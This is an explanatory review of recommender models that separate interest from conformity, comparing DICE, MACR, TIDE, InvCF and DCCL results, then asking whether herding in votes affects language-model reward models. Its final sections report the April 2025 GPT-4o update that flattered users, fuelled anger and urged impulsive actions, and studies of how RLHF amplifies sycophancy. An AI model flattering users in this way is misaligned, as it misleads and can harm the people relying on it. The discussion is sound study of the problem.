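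### A stronger test

To test both branches, a platform could train the model on its ordinary log, then show sales figures to a random half of its customers and hide them from the rest, keeping each item's position the same. Some weeks later, it would ask customers how much they liked the items, without showing any figures.

If the conformity branch deserves its name, its score should predict how much a visible figure changes a customer's behaviour. Suppose the shop divides the customers who look at one best-selling bicycle by their conformity score for it:

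| Conformity score | Bought with figure visible | Bought with figure hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Low | 8% | 7.5% | 0.5 points |

This pattern would be good evidence for the branch. If the difference were the same in both rows, the branch might still contain the bicycle's popularity, but it wouldn't show which customers care about popularity. The comparison has to involve customers who saw the same bicycle. Otherwise a branch that had only memorised sales could pass, because large figures probably influence people more than small ones. A large shop could easily supply 2,000 customers for each of the four groups, which would give the 4.5-point gap between the rows a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

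The interest branch should predict who buys when the popularity figure is hidden and who is later glad they bought. Surveying only buyers would distort the results, since a visible figure attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have bought. For films or songs, the platform could pay a random sample of users to try assigned items. Their answers would also show what DICE's near-zero overlap means. If training had biased the interest branch against popular items, its scores for people who enjoyed a hit would be lower than its scores for people who enjoyed an obscure item just as much.

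The test would work best with new or little-known items, whose popularity customers don't already know. It would also miss conformity to friends.

Parts of this test already exist. Music Lab showed download counts to some visitors, hid them from others, and collected ratings. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) used its data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* to model two decisions, whether to play a song and whether to download it. They conclude that the counts affected only the decision to play. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* therefore measures a song's quality by the chance that someone who plays it then downloads it. This would be a useful standard for an interest branch trained on plays, but Music Lab has too little data on each visitor to train one.

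An experiment in a Beijing restaurant chain came closer to combining randomly assigned popularity information with questions afterwards. The researchers recorded orders for a week in October 2006 and then put placards on randomly selected tables (Duke Today, 2009). In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) report that demand for the five most popular dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent when diners saw them ranked. Placards that only named sample dishes had no significant effect, so the increase came from the popularity information rather than from the dishes being mentioned.

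Diners who saw the ranking were also more satisfied with their meal, while those who saw the sample dishes were not. Following the crowd seems to have helped these people, perhaps because they didn't know the menu. Cai and colleagues found modest evidence that infrequent customers responded more strongly, a pattern that a good conformity branch should reproduce. They had no such model to test, and the DICE and TIDE studies lacked an experiment like this one for checking theirs.

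## When does a separated signal beat learning directly from behaviour?

Two-branch models beat plain behavioural learning most clearly when popularity differs between the training and test data. On ordinary later clicks, their advantage shrinks and sometimes disappears. On people's own ratings, the results are few and mixed. Any comparison should include the plain backbone, because a method can beat other corrections and still do worse than the backbone alone.

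### When popularity shifts

Zheng and colleagues added DICE to matrix factorisation and to LightGCN and tested it on two sets of film ratings. Popular films were much scarcer in the test data than in most of the training data. The table gives Recall@20, including results for weighting each interaction by inverse popularity.

| Data and backbone | Plain backbone | Inverse popularity weighting | DICE | DICE's gain over plain |
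|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 0.1286 | 0.1335 | 0.1634 | 27% |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.1378 | 0.1394 | 0.1812 | 31% |
| Netflix, matrix factorisation | 0.1122 | 0.1058 | 0.1258 | 12% |
| Netflix, LightGCN | 0.1026 | 0.1101 | 0.1420 | 38% |

DICE came out ahead in all four cases, so its gain doesn't depend on one dataset or backbone. Weighting improved results slightly in three cases and worsened them in one. But almost any method that ranks popular films lower would do well on this test, and DICE's gain on MovieLens disappeared when it drew its negative items at random.

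Most of the training data (60% of all records) had the usual skew towards popular films, but another 10% of all records were sampled evenly, like the test data. Every model trained on both kinds, so the comparison is fair, but a platform that trains only on its ordinary log may see a different gain. Zheng and colleagues varied the evenly sampled share from nothing to 20% of the data, and DICE beat a version of inverse popularity weighting every time. They left the plain backbone out of that experiment, so it doesn't show how much DICE gains over plain learning when none of the training data is evenly sampled.

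Wei and colleagues tested MACR, which subtracts what popularity alone predicts, on five datasets. They spread the test data evenly over the items. These are their Recall@20 figures:

| Dataset | Matrix factorisation | With MACR | LightGCN | With MACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news) | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.127 |
| Globo (news) | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| MovieLens | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
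| Yelp | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| Gowalla | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.077 |

On Globo, MACR found roughly 15 times as many relevant articles as plain matrix factorisation, mainly because the plain model found so few. A few stories attract most of the site's readers, and a model that keeps recommending them scores almost zero when every story counts equally. Even MACR found fewer than 5% of the relevant articles.

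Tuning also helped MACR. The size of its subtraction depends on a constant, c, which Wei and colleagues chose using validation data. Zhang and colleagues object that methods such as MACR rely on validation data whose popularity resembles that of the test data. A shop doesn't know how popular its bicycles will be next season, so it couldn't choose c this way.

On Adressa, MACR recommended the most popular articles less often than the plain model did, yet it reached more of the people who went on to read them. Showing those articles less often to everyone would have reached fewer of their readers, so this result suggests that MACR was also better at choosing whom to show them to.

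Nearly all of that improvement came from correcting for item popularity, and probably little of it from accounting for differences in how strongly people conform. When Wei and colleagues removed MACR's user branch, their measure of conformity, Recall@20 on Adressa fell only from 0.109 to 0.106. Removing the item branch cut it to 0.089, close to the plain model's 0.085.

### The cost when popularity stays the same

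A method that does well under a popularity shift may do badly without one. Zhang and colleagues tested InvCF, which ranks items by its preference branch alone, in both situations. They trained it on short-video data from the Chinese company Tencent, then tested it on validation data with the same spread of popularity as the training data and on test data with a much more even spread. They also tried three penalties to keep the branches apart. The table shows NDCG@20 with matrix factorisation as the backbone.

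| Model | Same spread as in training | Much more even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorisation | 0.0542 | 0.0081 |
| InvCF, penalty based on straight-line distance | 0.0863 | 0.0135 |
| InvCF, distance correlation | 0.0748 | 0.0165 |
| InvCF, maximum mean discrepancy | 0.0475 | 0.0182 |

Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much two distributions differ. The version of InvCF that used it performed best when popularity shifted, but was the only one to do worse than the plain model when popularity stayed the same. Among the three versions, each improvement under the shift came with worse performance without it. The weights on the penalties may also have differed, so these figures are better evidence of a trade-off than of which penalty to use.

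The other two versions beat the plain model in both columns, which seems to contradict the idea of a trade-off. But InvCF also changes the training loss, which may account for much of its lead over plain matrix factorisation.

### When people rate randomly chosen items

Zhang and colleagues also tested InvCF on Yahoo! R3, where listeners rated songs picked at random. The researchers ranked the whole catalogue for each listener, not just the random songs, so the scores avoid the problem of very short candidate lists.

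With matrix factorisation, InvCF raised Recall@20 from 0.1063 to 0.1566, a gain of 47%. With LightGCN, it raised Recall@20 from 0.1478 to 0.1515, a gain of only 2.5%. Replacing matrix factorisation with plain LightGCN therefore achieved most of the improvement that came from adding InvCF to matrix factorisation.

InvCF's loss explains most of the larger gain. BPR compares the chosen item with one negative item at a time, while InvCF uses a softmax loss, which compares it with many at once. Zhang and colleagues tested that loss without any separation and then added the two steps that separate preference from popularity:

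| Version of matrix factorisation | Recall@20 |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1063 |
| Softmax loss, no separation | 0.1470 |
| Softmax loss and independence penalty | 0.1457 |
| Softmax loss and swapped popularity vectors | 0.1464 |
| Softmax loss and both steps (InvCF) | 0.1566 |

The change of loss accounts for about 81% of the total increase. Neither separation step raised Recall when used alone, but together they raised the softmax model's score by 6.5%, which is a much better estimate of the benefit of separation than the headline 47%.

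In the list of settings for InvCF, the penalty that encourages independence between the branches has a weight of zero in three of the ten combinations of dataset and backbone. It can't have contributed to InvCF's gain in those three.

The results on Coat, the dataset from a simulated shop, are harder to interpret. InvCF raised NDCG@20 from 0.0361 to 0.2059 with matrix factorisation, and from 0.1574 to 0.1819 with LightGCN. Coat contains hardly any conformity to remove, so the gain with matrix factorisation was probably large because the plain model was very poor. The dataset has only 2,776 interactions, and plain LightGCN scored more than four times as high as plain matrix factorisation.

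On the same data, adding MACR to LightGCN cut Recall@20 by almost two-thirds, from 0.2658 to 0.0939. LightGCN also did worse with MACR than without it on all three of the shifted Tencent test sets.

The choice of c may have contributed to these failures. Wei and colleagues searched for c between 20 and 40, while Zhang and colleagues appear to have tried only values of 0.1 or less. A value that small subtracts almost nothing, so popular items keep their advantage. The right value depends on the scale of the matching scores, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. Still, MACR went from large gains to large losses between the two sets of experiments, so it is risky for a platform that can't check c against future data.

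### When the test is later clicks or ratings

TIDE is designed to remove the effect of conformity while keeping the effect of quality. Zhao and colleagues compared it with DICE and PDA on later clicks and on ratings from the same period as those clicks. PDA adds a forecast of each item's popularity to its rankings, and the table also includes a version without the forecast. All the methods used matrix factorisation. The table reports Recall@20 for clicks and, for ratings, Precision@3 for highly rated items.

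| Method | Douban clicks | Douban ratings | Amazon clicks | Amazon ratings | Ciao clicks | Ciao ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0227 | 0.4422 | 0.0130 | 0.6940 | 0.0142 | 0.5487 |
| DICE | 0.0219 | 0.4433 | 0.0114 | 0.6925 | 0.0171 | 0.5513 |
| PDA without forecast | 0.0350 | 0.4254 | 0.0147 | 0.6959 | 0.0165 | 0.5846 |
| PDA | 0.0400 | 0.4216 | 0.0193 | 0.6996 | 0.0247 | 0.5282 |
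| TIDE with conformity | 0.0417 | 0.3915 | 0.0238 | 0.7059 | 0.0258 | 0.5462 |
| TIDE without conformity | – | 0.4648 | – | 0.7176 | – | 0.5872 |

On Douban, predicting what people will watch clearly conflicts with predicting what they will rate highly. PDA found far more of the films people went on to watch than the plain model did, but fewer of its top three recommendations were films they rated highly. TIDE with conformity left in was the best method for clicks and the worst for ratings. Setting its conformity term to zero made it the best for ratings. DICE roughly tied with the plain model on both.

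The differences in ratings are modest. If each method picked three films for each of 100 users, about 133 of the plain model's 300 picks would be highly rated, compared with 126 for PDA and 139 for TIDE without conformity.

Zhao and colleagues also ranked items using only TIDE's match between user and item, leaving out both quality and conformity. On Douban, this scored 0.3926, well below the plain model. Removing only what TIDE labels conformity therefore worked better than removing everything related to popularity. A version trained with the quality term but no conformity term scored 0.4439, about the same as the plain model, so TIDE's gain depended on modelling conformity during training and removing it afterwards.

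The pattern is weaker on Amazon's CD data, where PDA improved on the plain model in both tests. TIDE did better on ratings than the plain model even with conformity left in, and removing conformity helped a little more. On this dataset, recent popularity seems to help identify albums that people like, so removing it entirely could lose something useful.

On Ciao, a product review site, PDA's forecast again improved results on clicks and worsened them on ratings, but the rating test appears to be very small. Zhao and colleagues' rating scores for Ciao are all whole multiples of 1/390, which is what a test with 130 users and three recommendations each would produce. If so, TIDE without conformity recommended 229 highly rated items, PDA without its forecast recommended 228, and the plain model recommended 214. TIDE's one-item lead over PDA is negligible, and chance could account for much of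 its 15-item lead over the plain model.

InvCF also improved predictions of later behaviour, although it leaves popularity out of its rankings. When Zhang and colleagues trained on earlier Douban records and tested on later ones, Recall@20 rose from 0.0289 to 0.0321 with matrix factorisation. When they trained on weekday data from Meituan, a food-ordering service, and tested on weekend data, it rose from 0.2343 to 0.2780. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the two branches from that of the softmax loss, so they don't show that a separated preference signal predicts later choices better.

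*BPL* (Kang, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study of star ratings, found a similar conflict between tests. It compared ordinary training with a doubly robust correction on three datasets. Ordinary training was more accurate than the correction for items that people had chosen themselves, but less accurate for items shown to them at random.

To find out where the correction helped, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how likely each user was to rate each item. On Yahoo! R3, the correction reduced errors for songs a listener was unlikely to rate and increased them for songs the listener was likely to rate. The correction mainly accounts for which items people rate, not for conformity, so the result is only indirect evidence about two-branch models. But a shop faces much the same trade-off if it wants both to suggest bicycles a customer would never have found alone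 and to predict what she will buy next.

Kang and colleagues designed BPL to perform well on both kinds of test. When a user-item pair resembles the recorded ratings, BPL learns more from an ordinary model's predictions. For other pairs, it learns more from those of its own predictions that it estimates to be reliable. They report that it did perform well on both, so a platform may be able to avoid at least part of the trade-off.

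### A live test at Kuaishou

DCCL is the only one of these methods with results from a live comparison between two-branch models. Zhao and colleagues ran it for five days on Kuaishou, a short-video app with around a billion users, alongside plain matrix factorisation, DICE and MACR. Each model supplied candidate videos to the app's recommender. The test measured the share of recommended videos that users watched for longer than a set time and the share that they liked. DCCL scored highest on both, with a rate of long views 7.4% higher than MACR's and a rate of likes 41.8% higher.

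A live test has a big advantage over replaying a log, because people respond to the model's own recommendations. The gain in long views was largest for unpopular videos, so DCCL didn't succeed just by promoting popular ones.

But long views and likes are also the behaviour that DCCL learned to predict. Someone may watch a video to the end because everyone is talking about it, or like it because thousands of others have. The test shows that DCCL predicted and encouraged these actions better, but not that users were happier with what they saw. Five days is too short to find out whether they would tire of the recommendations. The results have no margins of error, and likes are rare enough on Kuaishou that a 42% rise may be a small absolute change.

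The platform could have asked a random sample of users in each group whether they preferred DCCL's recommendations. The papers on DICE, MACR, TIDE, InvCF and DCCL report no such survey.

As with InvCF, DCCL's offline results don't show how much of the gain comes from separating preference from conformity. DCCL raised the hit ratio, the share of users with at least one relevant item in their list, by 22% over plain matrix factorisation on Yelp and by 45% on Kuaishou's videos. Both of its branches use a contrastive loss, which works much like the softmax loss that produced most of InvCF's gain. Zhao and colleagues found that either of DCCL's two extra losses alone gave a smaller improvement than both together. They didn't test a model with a single set of vectors and the same kind of loss, which would show how much the second branch contributes.

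### Why DICE scores 0.163 in one paper and 0.011 in another

Zheng and colleagues report a Recall@20 of 0.163 for DICE on MovieLens-10M. Wei and colleagues report 0.011 for the same method, with the same backbone and on a dataset of the same name. The two teams prepared the data very differently:

| | DICE's paper | MACR's paper |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as choosing a film | A five-star rating | Any rating |
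| Users | 37,962 | 69,166 |
| Films | 4,819 | 8,790 |
| Interactions | 1,371,473 | 5,000,415 |
| Evenly sampled records in DICE's training data | 10% of all records | None |
| Penalty between DICE's branches | Distance correlation | Straight-line distance |
| Recall@20, plain matrix factorisation | 0.1286 | 0.009 |
| Recall@20, DICE | 0.1634 | 0.011 |

Plain matrix factorisation's score also fell sharply, so the main cause is the test, not a faulty copy of DICE. A random list of 20 films would have a Recall of about 0.004 in the first test and 0.002 in the second. Plain matrix factorisation did about 31 times better than chance in the first test and 4 times better in the second. Neither paper changes the conditions one at a time, so their results don't show which condition matters most.

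The definition of a choice also changes what the scores measure. Wei and colleagues count a one-star rating as a success in their test, because it shows that the person chose to watch and rate the film. Their scores measure how well a model predicts which films people will rate, while Zheng and colleagues' scores are closer to measuring how well it predicts people's favourites.

The relative gains are easier to compare. In Wei and colleagues' figures, DICE's Recall is about 22% higher than the plain model's, but the figures are rounded to three decimals, so the gain could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Zheng and colleagues' 27% lies within that range. The results differ for the hit ratio and NDCG, which DICE raised in Zheng and colleagues' test but slightly lowered in Wei and colleagues' test.

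The TIDE and DCCL papers bring the number of sets of results for DICE with matrix factorisation to four. The figures are changes in Recall@20, except in the DCCL paper, which uses the hit ratio.

| Source of the comparison | Test data | DICE compared with the plain backbone |
|---|---|---|
| DICE's paper | Popular films thinned out | 27% higher on MovieLens, 12% higher on Netflix |
| MACR's paper | Spread evenly over items | 15% higher on Adressa, 13% higher on Gowalla, also higher on three datasets with very low scores |
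| TIDE's paper | Clicks in the final period | 4% lower on Douban, 12% lower on Amazon, 20% higher on Ciao |
| DCCL's paper | Ordinary test data | 2% higher on Yelp, 1% higher on short videos |

DICE improved Recall in every test where popularity was evened out, including those run by other researchers. On ordinary data its results were inconsistent and often close to the plain model's. We would expect this if DICE mainly corrects for popularity. If its branches captured interest itself, it should also have beaten the plain model on TIDE's rating test, but the two roughly tied on all three datasets.

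None of the last three comparisons is entirely neutral, because each team was proposing a rival method and had more reason to tune its own. Wei and colleagues also had to replace DICE's best penalty, distance correlation, with a less demanding one because it needed more memory than their graphics card had.

### Do the gains require two branches?

Several methods with a single set of vectors have matched or beaten two-branch models under a popularity shift. On DICE's own MovieLens test, Ren and colleagues' adjusted vectors scored slightly higher than DICE. Zhang and colleagues compared InvCF with sDRO, which keeps a single set of vectors and trains them to improve results for the worst-served users. On the most even Tencent test, sDRO raised Recall@20 from the plain model's 0.0132 to 0.0242, and InvCF raised it to 0.0272, so sDRO achieved about 79% of InvCF's improvement.

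On Tencent data with the same popularity distribution as the training data, sDRO had a Recall@20 of 0.1318, compared with 0.1246 for InvCF and 0.0919 for the plain model. A platform that expects only small changes in popularity might therefore do better without the second branch.

Weighting by inverse popularity, which DICE clearly outperformed in 2021, has also improved. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, combine it with a loss that ranks all of a user's items together. They argue that DICE is limited because it considers only the relative popularity of two items at a time. On six datasets, with test data spread evenly over the items, their method consistently beat the other corrections they tried.

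Zhu and colleagues use a training schedule that is almost the reverse of DICE's. They begin with nearly ordinary training and gradually strengthen the weights, because they think strong early weights prevent a model from learning good vectors. DICE applies its interest and conformity losses most strongly at the start and then weakens them. Researchers haven't settled when a correction should act during training, and a two-branch model might improve with a different schedule.

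Their loss is also a form of softmax, and they cite evidence that such losses cope better with changes in the data. This fits the results for InvCF, where the softmax loss contributed more than the separation. Comparing a two-branch model that uses a softmax loss with a plain backbone that uses BPR can't show what the second branch adds.

The backbone's effect on the need for a correction is less clear. In *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026) study methods that discount clicks that look like mistakes. In several of their settings, LightGCN with ordinary training was hard to beat. They suggest that LightGCN already fills in sparse data by sharing information between connected users and items. That could explain why InvCF improved LightGCN so little on Yahoo! R3.

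Other results point the opposite way. Wei and colleagues found that plain LightGCN recommended popular items even more often than matrix factorisation, and DICE gained more with LightGCN than with matrix factorisation on both of its film datasets. Sharing information may help with rarely chosen items but also spread the influence of popular ones, so its overall effect could depend on the data.

Zeng and colleagues also show how correcting one problem can worsen another. The methods they study treat a click as suspicious if the model predicts it poorly. Clicks on obscure items can be hard to predict only because the training data contains few of them, so discounting them can shift the training signal towards popular items. A shop that did this before training DICE would give less weight to the purchases that DICE treats as the best evidence of interest.

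### Which conditions favour separation

The evidence supports different choices in different situations:

| Situation | Does separation help? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity will be much more even than in the training data | Usually | Fairly strong, with gains from several teams and datasets, though single-vector methods gain too |
| The log has little conformity | No clear reason to expect it | Weak, since only Coat tests this and it is very small |
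| Popularity will stay much the same and the goal is to predict clicks | Often little or not at all | Moderate, because results vary with the method, loss and dataset |
| The goal is high ratings, and the model can keep quality while removing conformity | Probably a little | Weak, with one paper and modest gains |
| The goal is high ratings, and the model removes popularity altogether | Sometimes, but it can do harm | Weak, with mixed results from the same paper |
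| Customers differ greatly in how much they follow the crowd | It should in theory | Untested, because these papers don't measure each person's conformity independently |

The last situation, a shop with some customers like the office worker and others like the sports enthusiast, originally motivated two-branch models. None of the accuracy gains shows that these models can tell such customers apart. MACR's user branch made almost no difference, and DICE roughly tied with the plain model on ratings.

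A shop can test with little effort whether the second branch is worth having. It can give the plain backbone the same loss, method of choosing negative items and validation data as the two-branch model, then compare the two on customers' ratings as well as their later purchases. If the two-branch model's lead disappears, the shop can keep the better training method and leave out the second branch.

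## Do votes and ratings used to train language models have the same problem?

Language models also learn from people's choices, including public votes that people cast while they can see the running score. These votes can reflect conformity, just as purchases can. People give private ratings, such as a thumbs-up in a chat, without seeing how others voted, and the best-known fault of these ratings is something other than conformity.

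### From votes to a reward model

To teach a language model which answers people prefer, developers often first train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and scores the answer. Hugging Face's guide *Using LLaMA models with TRL* trains one on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers. Each pair comes from the same question, and the answer with the higher vote score counts as preferred. The loss is the same as BPR's, with the preferred answer as the chosen item and the other as the negative item. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

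*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used votes on a larger scale, with 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit in the first stage of training its preference models. A Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + up-votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Seven up-votes give a score of 3 and fifteen give 4, so an early lead that roughly doubles an answer's votes adds as much to its score as the asker's acceptance. The paper describes no adjustment for when each answer appeared.

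Herding probably does less damage to a reward model than to a recommender. A recommender has a separate vector for each bicycle, so it can learn that one bicycle is popular. A reward model has only the text, so an answer that wins by luck has little effect on its scores unless other lucky answers have similar text. If herding reversed 10% of labels at random, an answer that would otherwise win 80% of its comparisons would win 74%, and it would still come out ahead in a large dataset. Herding that favours a particular kind of text is a more serious risk. If quick, confident answers get the first votes and later voters follow, the reward model will learn to overvalue them.

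### Keeping only the comments that came from behind

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (SHP; Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses one part of this problem. It contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and SHP includes the pair only if the later comment has the higher score. (One line of the documentation reverses this rule, but the main explanation and the data fields agree on it.) An earlier comment has had more time to collect votes, so its higher score might only reflect greater exposure. A later comment with a higher score got it despite having less time. DICE uses similar reasoning when it treats the choice of an unpopular item as evidence of interest.

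The rule limits the advantage of posting early, but it doesn't stop people from following a visible score. Suppose one comment appears an hour after another, and its first few readers happen to like it. Its score rises, Reddit moves it up the page, and later readers see it there with its higher score. By evening it has 40 points and the earlier comment has 15. SHP would record a preference for the later comment, although much of its lead came from herding and its position on the page.

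Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that herding may make their labels differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. They say it is unclear whether herding changes people's preferences temporarily or permanently.

The rule also means that the first comment on a post can appear only as the worse of two, however good it is, because the preferred comment is always the later one. DICE's interest loss treats best-sellers in much the same way. A reward model trained on the dataset could learn to reward signs that a comment came late, such as a reference to what others have already said. The dataset's documentation reports no test for this.

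The larger of two reward models that the team trained on SHP and other data predicts 72.8% of the test labels correctly. Those labels come from the same kind of votes, so the figure doesn't show how well the model would predict independent judgements. In the documentation, the team also suggests training only on pairs whose scores have a large ratio, because these give a stronger signal. That makes sense if people vote independently, but herding also widens the gaps between scores, so the filter may also favour the comments that benefited most from herding. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, has over a million examples and includes data from Stack Exchange.

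### Correcting each vote for what the voter saw

A more direct approach is to model how each vote depended on the score and position at the time. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, do this for Stack Exchange, where they could reconstruct the order of the votes. Their method, CVA, assumes that

probability that a vote is an up-vote = σ(q + λ × R + ν × L + β / (1 + D))

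Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's length relative to the others, and D is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. λ and β measure how strongly a community responds to earlier votes and to position, respectively, and ν is the effect of length for each question. Training finds the values that best explain the recorded votes, with a penalty on large values.

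This resembles a two-branch model with one branch for quality and the other for the voter's circumstances. It has an important advantage over DICE because the same answer receives votes at different scores and positions, which helps separate the effects of score and position from the answer's quality.

CVA then asks how people would have voted if the answer had been in a different place, or if its earlier votes had been evenly split. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and length makes no difference:

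| Answer | Quality (q) | What voters saw | Chance of an up-vote | Chance at the top with even votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | First place, 90% positive | 83% | 77% |
| B | 0.5 | Fourth place, 50% positive | 77% | 82% |

A does better in the logged votes, but B does better when both have the same position and the same split of earlier votes. CVA computes its final quality estimates by averaging over the positions and vote histories found across the whole community, much as PDA gives all items the same mix of popularity.

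In effect, votes that go against the majority count for more. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented answers, each with three up-votes and three down-votes. One gets all its up-votes first, while the other's up-votes and down-votes alternate. The first ends with the lower estimated quality, −0.146 compared with −0.118, because its down-votes went against a clear positive majority. Both figures are negative because CVA discards each answer's first vote, here an up-vote. The drawback is that the first vote is the only one that can't have been influenced by earlier votes on the same answer.

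### Does CVA's herding measure capture herding?

To compare conformity across communities, Liu and colleagues divide the probability that each vote agrees with the current majority by the probability that it disagrees, then take the geometric mean of these ratios. They find high conformity in mathematical communities such as MathOverflow and low conformity in communities about politics and philosophy.

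But the probabilities depend partly on the answer's quality, so people can agree with the majority without following it. Suppose voters ignore the score, and an answer is good enough that 90% of them approve of it. Once it has a positive majority, each new vote agrees with that majority 90% of the time, and the ratio is 9. If only 60% approve, the ratio is 1.5. Mathematicians may recognise a correct proof more consistently than people recognise a good political argument. λ would be a better basis for comparison because it applies only to the effect of earlier votes.

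### How well CVA recovers quality

Liu and colleagues first tested CVA on artificial votes for answers whose true quality was known. In the politics community, the correlation between estimated and true rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.488 for CVA, 0.378 for raw votes and 0.483 for the Chinese Voting Process (CVP), an older method that corrects for herding. CVA had the highest correlation in all eight communities they report in detail. But the test favoured CVA because they generated the votes from its own formula. Even so, in the politics community CVA put only about 74% of pairs of answers in the same order as the true ranking.

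The quality of real answers isn't known, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, score two substitutes: how positive the comments on an answer were and how helpful the answer was. The table gives Kendall's τ for four of the eight communities.

| Community | Comments: raw votes | Comments: CVP | Comments: CVA | Helpfulness: raw votes | Helpfulness: CVP | Helpfulness: CVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
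| Politics | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.175 | 0.082 | 0.214 | 0.257 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.027 | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.182 |
| MathOverflow | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.150 |
| Code Golf Meta | 0.166 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.180 | 0.151 | 0.157 |

On politics, CVA agrees with the helpfulness scores on about 63% of pairs, compared with 54% for raw votes. Among the 120 largest communities, CVA correlated more strongly than raw votes with the comment measure in 79% and with the helpfulness measure in 81%. It did better than both raw votes and CVP in about three-quarters of the communities. The paper's text describes CVA as best on comments in all eight communities, but in its results raw votes did much better than CVA on Code Golf Meta.

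These results suggest that the correction usually helps, but the two substitutes don't provide independent support. A single prompt asked GPT-4o for both scores and told it to consider the comments when judging helpfulness. Liu and colleagues regard comments as more independent than votes because they take more effort to write. Commenters can still see the vote score, so herding may affect comments too.

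The method also depends on strong assumptions. It treats length as the only outside factor that affects both an answer's circumstances and people's votes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perceived quality affects the next vote but not earlier ones, which is hard to believe of an answer that was good from the start. Because Stack Exchange doesn't publish reading data, CVA can't explain why someone read an answer and voted at all, only whether the vote is positive.

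A developer could use CVA's quality estimates instead of raw scores to choose the preferred answer in each training pair. It is not known whether this would produce a better reward model. Searches turned up no study comparing a reward model trained on votes corrected for herding with one trained on raw votes. Liu and colleagues re-rank existing answers but train no reward model. A fair comparison would need judgements from people who hadn't seen the scores, because a test on ordinary votes would favour the model that had learned to predict herding.

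Replacing the human voters with language models might not help. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), early choices predicted later popularity among language models better than the items' appeal did, even when social influence was weak.

### When nobody else's vote is visible

Someone who presses thumbs-up in a chat doesn't see a count of other people's votes, so they can't be following it. Hiding scores or adjusting for earlier votes would therefore make no difference. But people may prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so private feedback can still encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

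OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began rolling back the update three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy.

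This is an early assessment by the company itself, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. Like the recommenders that did well on later clicks, the model had done well on a measure close to the feedback that helped train it.

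Sycophancy differs from conformity because the model adjusts its answers to please the user, rather than the user adjusting their ratings to match other people's. A user may sincerely enjoy flattery and give it a thumbs-up, but that rating may still be a poor guide to whether the answer was correct or good for them.

People's preference for agreement may also be weaker than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much responses agreed with the user in three datasets of individual people's choices. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

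| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. In the remaining cases, much of the preference for agreement came from those where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on claims where the model should have pushed back. The differences between datasets suggest that the outcome depends on who judges and what they are asked to do.

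Even a small average gap may matter once a model trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that a single measure of bias in people's comparisons determines whether the learned reward favours agreement, and so whether further training amplifies agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, even though the people who chose the answers were right each time.

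Private votes have other faults. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that an answer's style and the delay before it appears can influence votes, and that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

### Language models that recommend items

Popularity can influence a language model's suggestions even without votes. Some recommenders use a language model to suggest what someone should watch next, based on a list of films they have watched. Famous films appear often in the model's training text, so it may suggest them regardless of the person's taste. The viewing history also reflects popularity, as it does in any recommender.

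Asking a model for less obvious recommendations doesn't solve this. In *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried asking a model for diverse films or telling it not to recommend only popular ones. When asked for diversity, the model mostly chose popular films from different genres, and its recommendations became less accurate. The second prompt added some niche films, but not enough for people who mainly watch them.

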